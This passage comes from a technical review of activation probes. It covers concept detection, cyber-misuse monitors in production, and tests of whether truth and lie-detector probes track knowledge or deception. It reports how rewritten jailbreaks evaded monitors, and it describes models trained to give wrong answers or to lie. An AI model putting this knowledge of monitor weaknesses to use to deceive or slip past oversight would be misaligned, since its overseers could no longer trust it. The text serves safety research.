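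LAT averaged 0.712, far below the supervised methods, and was close to chance in one layer of the 9B model. Wu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which only about 1% of the examples were positive. They set a threshold and measured how well each method found the positives without raising false alarms. The ranking stayed much the same, but LAT and PCA did substantially worse.

However, AxBench's version of LAT omits much of what Zou and colleagues recommend. It doesn't use a template to ask the model about the concept, so the activations come from ordinary tokens in a response. It also pairs these activations at random, without labels, which makes it almost equivalent to plain PCA. Two random tokens differ in many ways, such as the word, its grammatical role and the topic, and the presence of one particular concept is unlikely to be the largest difference.

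Wu and colleagues also found no significant difference when they fitted LAT to the positive texts alone, which suggests that LAT gained little from the contrast between texts with and without the concept. Their result is good evidence that PCA on random pairs is a poor way to find a chosen concept in ordinary text, but it doesn't test the full LAT procedure.

Another limit of the benchmark is that most of its concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. Bag-of-words, which fits logistic regression to a text's word counts without using the Gemma model, has an AUROC of 0.914, only 0.028 below that of difference in means. Vocabulary is much less likely to reveal truth, since "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Spain" use almost the same words. AxBench is therefore only weak evidence about which method best detects falsehoods. Its ranking also doesn't hold for steering,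 where the linear probe scored slightly below LAT.

### SwordBench

In language models, the choice of token and layer complicates any comparison between methods. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing methods on three image models, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, which condense each picture into a single final vector. Its datasets included CelebA (celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling) and ISIC (skin-lesion images with labelled artefacts). The training sets generally contained 500 images with a given concept and 500 without it.

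| Method, on DINOv2 | AUROC, CelebA | AUROC, ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| PCA | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| LAT | 0.56 | 0.63 |

A linear support vector machine is a supervised classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. This classifier and logistic regression matched two nonlinear classifiers, which also scored 0.88 and 0.91. For these concepts, a single direction therefore captured about as much as the nonlinear classifiers did.

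Here, unlike in AxBench, logistic regression was clearly more accurate than difference in means. Many facial attributes occur together, and difference in means picks up whatever differs between the two groups, including attributes the researcher isn't studying. The average cosine similarity between an attribute's vector and the most similar vector for another CelebA attribute was 0.82 for difference in means and 0.17 for the support vector machine. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the supervised classifiers kept improving up to 500 training examples on CelebA, while difference in means levelled off at about 300. Difference in means would probably be at less of a disadvantage with fewer labels.

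LAT came last, even though it used labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues paired each image that had the concept with one that lacked it, which should have helped. But their formula omits Zou and colleagues' step of reversing every second difference, so PCA may have removed the signal when it subtracted the average. That would explain why LAT did worse than PCA without labels. So neither AxBench nor SwordBench fairly tests carefully constructed LAT, though both show how easily it fails when a step is missing.

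In SwordBench, Zaigrajew and colleagues added watermarks to images, which made classifiers less accurate, and then removed the watermark direction from the image vectors. In one test with SigLIP, removing LAT's direction recovered 96% of the lost accuracy, compared with 89% for difference in means and 61% for the support vector machine, even though LAT was much worse at detecting the watermark. When the images had noise or blur instead of watermarks, removing LAT's direction made the classifier's errors worse.

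### Probes in production

AI developers now use probes to detect misuse of their models. They have many labelled examples, so they train the probes as supervised classifiers. A major advantage of probes is their low compute use. They reuse the model's existing activations, whereas a second language model has to process the whole conversation again.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, but tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

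The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. False alarms count more because attacks are rare and a monitor that often interrupts normal users would be unusable.

| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
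| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

The averaged linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because so little of the text was harmful. If each of 50 harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt scores six points higher than the rest, the average score rises by only 0.0003. Taking the highest moving average avoids this dilution but gives long harmless prompts many more chances to trigger a false alarm. This version also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

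The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected transforms each activation with a small neural network, rather than reading it along a single direction. It then calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and outputs the highest of these averages. This design let them train the probe on short prompts and still detect attacks in long ones. A different probe trained directly on long prompts had a slightly lower error, 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

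In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower errors than any probe, although one passage in their paper says that a probe beat all the language models they tested. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as either Gemini model. The best arrangement used the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the remaining 8% or so of prompts. Its measured error was lower than that of either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide.

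The work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but it didn't solve the problem of determined attackers. When another model rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report better results for a probe compared with language models. They work at Reflection AI, which develops the model Beam, and their probe monitors both what users ask and what Beam does in response. The probe compresses the activation at each token from 5,120 numbers to 64 and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million passages, which a language model labelled by working through a detailed policy on cyber misuse.

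With each monitor's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations. A simpler probe without memory detected 83.3%, and Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, detected 72.7%.

These figures overstate the probe's lead over Kimi K3. The probe also flagged more of the harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. At deciding only whether a conversation contained any harm, the two were close, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was in locating the harm. The probe had also learned from labels produced by the same process as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On single requests from a separate benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when Alfano and colleagues allowed few false alarms.

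Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the existing processors reduced output speed by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Alfano and colleagues compare their design with six other recent probes, all of which use labels. Some still score each token linearly, including the one in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens. Others, including OpenAI's, first pass each activation through a small neural network, as Google's probe does.

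## Tests of whether a direction tracks truth or something correlated with it

A direction can score well on labelled answers without tracking truth, because another feature of the test questions may correlate with the right answers. To test for this, researchers add a feature unrelated to the answer, or vary one that usually accompanies the right answer, and check which feature the method has picked up.

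Farquhar and colleagues ran such tests on CCS, CRC by PCA, and k-means, which sorts the contrast-pair differences into two clusters. Their theorems had shown that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth, but not what CCS finds in practice. They used DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, along with T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

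### Random words

In the first test, each contrast pair consisted of two copies of a film review, one ending with a statement that its sentiment was "positive" and the other with a statement that it was "negative". Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" for the other half. They scored each probe on whether it classified the sentiment correctly and whether it separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews.

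On Chinchilla, all three methods classified sentiment well before the change. After it, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the two words with high accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in their starting weights, but they split into groups, and many runs separated the words perfectly.

As with letter counts, the word appears in both texts, so the methods can detect it only if the model also represents combinations of the word and the answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives this explanation. Suppose the "positive" text scores 5 more than the "negative" text along some direction when Banana follows, but only 1 more when Shed follows. Subtracting the average difference of 3 leaves +2 for every Banana pair and −2 for every Shed pair. If truth contributes only +1 or −1 along another direction, PCA will choose the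 direction that separates the words.

The test is harsh because the methods read the activation at the last token, which is now the random word. Even so, when Chinchilla had to choose between two topics for a text, the right choice remained more prominent than the random word. PCA and k-means still found the right choice, while CCS sometimes found the word instead. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some CCS runs still found them.

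Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, which suggests that the activations still contained the right answers. But they measured its accuracy on the training examples, where overfitting can inflate it. *Cluster-norm* provides better evidence because it repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with 30% of the examples held out for testing. Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy on sentiment, while CCS reached 53%.

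### A character's opinion

Real datasets don't contain stray occurrences of the word "banana", so the next test used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review came "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, then "What do you think? I think it is" and the answer. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. On T5-FLAN-XXL, mentioning the opinion once had too little effect, so Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it in several ways.

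The probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. The prompt also makes agreement with Alice the natural continuation, since everyone copies her. Whichever explanation is right, the methods did not find the sentiment.

A further test, without a stated opinion, gave Chinchilla three examples of Alice choosing between two topics for a text, followed by a new text. In the modified version, Alice is an anti-capitalist who deliberately gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company. Almost half the CCS runs then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly continued to give the right answer, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. *Cluster-norm* did not reproduce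 the effect on three other models, where accuracy stayed high. This result is therefore the least secure, but it is the most relevant to the worry that a probe might track a simulated character's views.

### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distraction. On TruthfulQA, they compared three prompts: a plain question, one that began with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and one that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla were more accurate with either of the last two prompts than with the plain question. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this shouldn't happen if the methods detect knowledge.

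The instructions seem mainly to have made truth more prominent in the activations, rather than changing what the model works out and so giving it more knowledge to detect. *Cluster-norm* repeated the test on a different set of true and false claims. Logistic regression, a linear probe trained with labels, was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so it could recover the same amount of information each time. The accuracy of CRC by PCA rose from 66% with the plain question to 79% with either of the other prompts.

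### Making distractions less prominent

Cluster normalisation tries to make features other than truth less prominent, so that unsupervised methods are less likely to pick them out. The researcher averages the two activations in each contrast pair, then groups pairs with similar averages, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters. Within each cluster, the researcher subtracts the Yes and No averages from their respective activations, as usual, and divides by the standard deviation. The researcher then runs CCS or CRC on the normalised activations from all the clusters.

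In the example with random words, successful clustering would put the Banana pairs in one group and the Shed pairs in the other. The average differences within the groups are 5 and 1, so subtracting each group's average from its pairs' differences leaves only the +1 or −1 from truth. Clustering uses the average of each pair because a pair contains one true text and one false one, so its average should reflect the random word but not which answer is correct.

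| Method, on Mistral-7B | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| CRC by PCA | 51% | 68% |
| CRC by PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 94% | 85% |

These figures are accuracies on the review's sentiment. The remaining gap to logistic regression is at least 8 points, and CRC by PCA gained almost nothing in the test with Alice. Most CCS probes in that test fell to chance on the sentiment but, unlike in the original test, only a few found Alice's opinion instead. Other models were more susceptible, though still less so than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

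The method relies on the averages not revealing the answer, which *Cluster-norm* acknowledges needs more investigation. This could fail with film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review. If the model had already computed the review's sentiment, the average could encode it. Clustering might then put all the positive reviews together, and subtracting the averages would remove information about truth, as it can in an unbalanced dataset.

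Cluster normalisation made practically no difference in the test of prompt wording, and it isn't designed to distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. It can remove Alice's stated opinion because, within the group where Alice says "positive", agreeing with Alice always means answering "positive". A character who believes common misconceptions is harder to remove, because the answers that agree with the character vary from question to question, just as the true answers do, and the shared text may give no basis for grouping the questions by what the character believes. Both truth and the character's beliefs would then remain after normalisation, and the direction found would probably track whichever was more prominent.

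### Supervised probes and negation

Labels help keep a probe from learning features unrelated to the answer, but it can still learn features that match the answer throughout the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) demonstrated this using negation in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on LLaMA-30B with labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Following earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell, they used small neural networks as probes, which weren't limited to a single direction.

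| Test | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts without negation | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, after broader training | 53% | 57% | 60% |

Accuracy below 50% means the probes tended to classify true negated statements as false. For the last row, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. These probes had been trained on every fact in its positive form and on many negations, but their accuracy was still only slightly better than chance. The results for companies were similar, with 72–77% accuracy on plain statements, 43–56% on negated ones and 57–63% after broader training.

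CCS did no better. When Levinstein and Herrmann paired each sentence with its negation, its accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest possible, to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and those with one an average of 0.04, so it had learned to detect "not". Subtracting each set's average activation should have made this difficult, but this probe was a neural network, which can separate two sets that have the same average. A linear probe could hardly have separated them so cleanly, though Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results overall from the other versions they tried.

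They also point out that researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and those tend to be statements that most people believe and can easily check. A direction that tracks "true and commonly believed" would therefore fit the labels as well as one that tracks "true", and adding negations to the training data can't solve this problem. Marks and Tegmark accept that their data can't separate these properties.

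### Statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark suspected that the trouble came partly from ambiguous or confusing statements. They built simpler datasets, each with one topic and one sentence structure, so that they could train a probe on one and test it on another with a different topic or structure.

| Dataset | Typical form |
|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]", with and without "not" |
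| Spanish words | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", with and without "not" |
| Numbers | "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" |
| Compound statements | Two statements about cities joined by "and" or "or" |
| Claims from earlier research | Less tidy statements about companies, general knowledge and other facts |
| Likely and unlikely text | Nonfactual text ending in the most probable token or the 100th most probable |

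The datasets were designed to avoid simple cues. For example, each country appeared about as often in false statements about cities as in true ones, so "China" at the end of a sentence wouldn't indicate whether the sentence was true. The last dataset tests whether a probe has merely learned how probable a text is.

In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were nearly perpendicular by layer 12 and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents truth alongside another feature, such as how closely the city and country names are associated. A close association, like that between "Paris" and "France", correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

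A little algebra shows why this could produce all three patterns. Let $t$ be the vector for truth and $a$ the vector for association, and suppose that they are perpendicular. The difference in means is then $t + a$ for plain statements and $t - a$ for negated ones, and

$$(t + a)\cdot(t - a) = \|t\|^2 - \|a\|^2$$

If association is stronger than truth, the result is negative, and a probe fitted to plain statements will classify negated ones backwards. If the two are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular and the probe is no better than chance on average. If truth is stronger, the probe carries over to negated statements. Adding the two differences cancels association and leaves $2t$, so training on both kinds of statement should help.

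Marks and Tegmark trained logistic regression, difference in means and CCS on either a single dataset or a dataset together with its opposite, then tested them on the other datasets. Including the opposite improved accuracy. Adding negated statements about cities helped mainly with negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although most of the test sets had nothing to do with numbers. When trained on both kinds of number statement, all three methods classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B.

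The choice of method mattered less than the training data and the model. Difference in means was less accurate than the other two methods in the 7B model and about as accurate in the larger ones. It did poorly in the 70B model, however, after training on statements about cities and their negations. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the true statements were improbable, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

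### What the words alone reveal

A transfer test is convincing only if the wording of the statements couldn't produce the same result. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a "floor", the accuracy of a classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as words and short letter sequences. For number statements and Spanish words, the comparison with Marks and Tegmark's published accuracies is as follows:

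| Training and test data | Text-only floor | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than", tested on "smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Both, tested on Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |

The text-only classifier gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it has learned to label a statement true when a high number comes first. The probe on the 13B model gets almost all of them wrong too, because true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in that model, as Marks and Tegmark's plots show. In the 70B model the two kinds of statement share a direction, but accuracy is still only 55%. The transfer to Spanish words is much stronger evidence that the probe tracks truth, because the wording alone gives only chance accuracy there.

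Some results that look respectable are also barely above the floor. Earlier research had used probes on a model's activations to predict the locations of places. For places in New York City, Garg found that the spelling of the names explained 33% of the variation in location, while the probe on LLaMA-2-70B explained 36%, a difference within the margin of error. For places around the world, the figures were 61% and 91%, so the activations clearly added information beyond the spelling. But the floor only covers cues that a simple classifier can learn from the training texts, so a probe that detects what people commonly believe could still score far above it.

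### Larger models and later layers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the model, not the probes. They trained four types of probe (logistic regression, difference in means, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network) on plain statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations.

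| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four types of probe performed about equally well. The trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so even a probe barely better than chance would have counted. They also tested only one layer of each model.

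Whether a probe trained on plain statements also works on negated ones can depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic regression on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always scored false ones above true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled both kinds.

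Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation, like $a$ in the algebra above, and how much lay along a general direction that doesn't, like $t$. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7, and about 33% each at layer 12. In later layers, the general direction had the larger share. Bao and colleagues had tested the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures they attribute to weaker models may have come from reading activations at slightly too early a layer.

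Bao and colleagues also trained probes on plain and negated statements together. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. Probes also carried over to ordinary questions. The model's own answers to a set of trivia questions were 55% correct. A support vector machine trained only on simple statements accepted 80% of these answers, and 64% of the accepted answers were correct. This is a modest improvement, and a user would still see many wrong answers.

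Poulis and colleagues found a clearer limit with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to these statements. Probes trained on the two-city version also transferred poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained some information about whether the count was right, but mostly not along the direction the other probes used. The harder statements were also longer, so length may be a confounder.

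Instructions also changed the direction. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the instruction, so a direction fitted under one prompt may be the wrong one under another. Probes often transferred better with the instruction, though. Those trained on sums with two operations did poorly on simple facts without it, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with it. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that LAT worked much better with a template that asks about the concept.

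These results are hard to reconcile with a single truth direction, but they don't suggest a separate one for every dataset either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specialised directions exist side by side. It tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and they transferred well between most of these domains. The angle between two probes, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well one would work in the other's domain. But the probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

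## Tests where a model's answers depart from what it knows

A probe for latent knowledge is useful only if it can be right when the model's answer is wrong, because anyone can get the model's answer by asking for it. On most benchmark questions, the model's answer matches what it knows, so a probe that had only learned to predict the answer would score about as well as one that tracked truth. To tell these probes apart, researchers need questions that a model answers wrongly even though it has the right information. They usually have to create these cases by misleading the model, training it to make mistakes, or telling it to lie.

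A probe's higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding what it knows. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a common result in which a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe on its activations gets 75%. The speaker questions whether this means the model knows the truth about the extra 5% and conceals it. Out of 100 questions, the model and the probe might both be right on 60, the probe alone on 15 and the model alone on 10. The 15 would look like hidden knowledge, but by the same reasoning the 10 would be facts that the model states without knowing them. Two imperfect readings of the same information would also produce this pattern.

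### Misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues tried to mislead their models by putting seven questions with absurd answers before the real question, including one that gave 42 as the square root of a banana. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate text would keep answering wrongly, even if it represented the right answer internally.

The prefix had a large effect on only one of the six models tested. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Zero-shot accuracy changed by about three points or less in the other five models, and rose in two of them.

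The result for UnifiedQA is hard to interpret because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The model may have done worse because the prompt was unfamiliar rather than because it was imitating falsehoods. Burns and colleagues also found that, without the prefix, UnifiedQA's two most likely tokens after a film review were "positive" and "negative". With it, the most likely tokens were irrelevant, and many were numbers. They take this as some evidence of imitation, since several answers in the prefix were numbers. But responding to a film review with a number seems like confusion, so the test shows only that CCS can keep working when the output is disrupted. It doesn't show that CCS works when a model asserts something false, and Burns and colleagues say that they did not test it on lying.

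CCS also stayed accurate despite the prefix only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. The figures above come from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues used activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, the prefix reduced the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a fall as in the model's own answers.

LAT showed a similar pattern when the prompt contained a misleading hint. On TruthfulQA with the 7B chat model, the hint reduced LAT's accuracy by 29.7% when Zou and colleagues read the last token, but by only 0.8% when they read the token that names the concept. A direction at the last token may partly track what the model is about to say. Reading the concept token does not reliably fix this, though, as the results on science questions showed.

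### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Fine-tuning gives a researcher much more control over a model's mistakes than a misleading prompt does. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, a model given Bob's name treats a sum as correct if it equals the true total with the first digit raised by one, so 32 + 45 = 87 counts as true. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, it answers according to whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

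In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy questions and can't tell when the model has stopped being truthful. The model gives the correct answer when the prompt contains Alice, so a probe could fit the training labels equally well by tracking the truth or the model's output. These two kinds of probe would give different answers when the prompt contains Bob.

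Mallen and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Each $A$ is an AUROC for distinguishing true answers from false ones. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's mistaken labels with Bob in the prompt. The ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor 0.53. A probe that repeated the model's output would recover about 0% of the gap, and one that matched the ceiling with Bob in the prompt would recover 100%.

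| Method | Trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Alice's easy questions | 60% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
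| CRC by PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CRC by PCA | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The best method had an AUROC of 0.79 on questions that were harder than its training questions and that the model had learned to get wrong. When the test questions weren't harder, it recovered 89% of the gap. This is good evidence that a linear probe can do more than repeat a model's answers. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels recovered 98% of the gap, so the activations on those prompts still contained almost all the information about truth. The other probes did worse mainly because they had learned a slightly wrong direction.

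Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Bob replaced Alice, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Both kinds of probe do well on Alice's questions, so in-distribution accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on held-out questions for Alice. This rule needs no examples of Bob's mistakes, so one could also use it on a model whose mistakes nobody has identified.

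CCS and CRC rarely switched to tracking the model's output, even in later layers, but they were less accurate to begin with. Their main advantage is that they can learn from questions nobody can label, yet they did worse when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones. CCS then recovered only 15% of the gap, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose its sign.

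A likely reason is that, across the full set of questions, "the answer this character would give" assigns Yes or No just as consistently as the correct answer does, so the CCS loss can't distinguish between them. Training only on Alice's contexts avoids this problem because her answers are the correct ones. But that requires someone to know in which contexts the model is truthful, which is a form of supervision.

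Prompt wording affected the unsupervised methods most. On Mistral-7B, mixing differently worded prompts reduced the share of the gap that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Mallen and colleagues then ended every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct, much as a LAT template does. With this ending, CRC trained on all the questions recovered 67%, up from 35% with the original single prompt, but logistic regression on contrast pairs fell to 65%.

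Some features of the experiment probably make the task easier than finding knowledge in an untrustworthy model. Each quirky model learned Alice's correct answers in the same fine-tuning as Bob's mistaken ones, on the same kind of question, which may have made truth unusually prominent. Most of the fine-tuning also changed the model only slightly, through a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share of the gap recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared. In several datasets, the prompt asks what Bob thinks, so a model that gives Bob's mistaken answer isn't lying.

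Mallen and colleagues also tested a way to detect that something is wrong without working out the right answer. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for a new question lay from it. With logistic regression probes, this distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. The detector may partly respond to the name, because it reached 0.78 on a dataset about authors, where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes. But it was nearly perfect on almost all the datasets where the models behaved differently for Bob, which suggests that it mostly detects the change in behaviour.

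### The LAT lie detector

Zou and colleagues built a detector to catch lies as a model writes them. For each token, it adds up the honesty scores from the middle 20 layers and reverses the sign, so a high total suggests dishonesty. They report that it detected deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements in conversations that looked quite different from its training prompts.

The evidence for this is mostly examples. In one, the model plays a student whose teacher has lost the gradebook and asks everyone to report their own grade. The model reports a D-, adding that it may be tempting to lie "and say that I did better". The detector flags those words, although the answer is honest. When the user then says that the student can't afford a bad grade, the model claims a B+, and the detector responds more strongly. It also flags a remark that a B+ is not so high "that it would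 raise suspicion". The detector therefore seems to respond to the subject of lying as well as to lies, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

Zou and colleagues also found that when the model answered honestly, it gave D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. They take this as a sign of potential dishonesty, but it could equally reflect uncertainty about how the story should continue. The only accuracy figure they report for the honesty vector is for telling honest instructions from dishonest ones. They give no rate of missed lies or false alarms, and leave a full evaluation to future work.

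"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" draws a stronger conclusion from TruthfulQA. Because LAT finds the true answer much more often than the standard scoring method does, the paper attributes most of the model's errors to dishonesty and suggests that larger models may be less honest. But the standard method scores each answer by the probability the model gives its text, and a model can give a common misconception a high probability without asserting it. Asking the 70B chat model how truthful each answer was raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2%, and a model that gives this information when asked is hardly concealing it.

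### Probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a supervised detector on almost the same prompts. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026), and call it the Apollo probe. Each training example pairs an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a simple factual statement missing its last five words. The probe learns to tell the two instructions apart from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. To judge a new response, it scores every token and compares the average with a threshold, which the researcher sets so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary responses.

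Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, instead of the average score of each response. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The drop is unexpected because single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would tend to make the original threshold too high. Perhaps some short responses had high averages but contributed few tokens to the pool, which would have made the threshold too low.

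Probes have done less well on later benchmarks. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers several kinds of lie, some prompted and some produced by training. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the benchmark labels a reply as one kind of lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The last condition excludes ordinary errors. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe was close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings, and another group found that similar probes worked poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

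Cooney and colleagues argue that both the good and the bad results are hard to interpret, because the models may not have been lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. If a researcher trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe this, or it may only learn to produce the words in response to certain questions. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and for most of them found limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposed to conceal.

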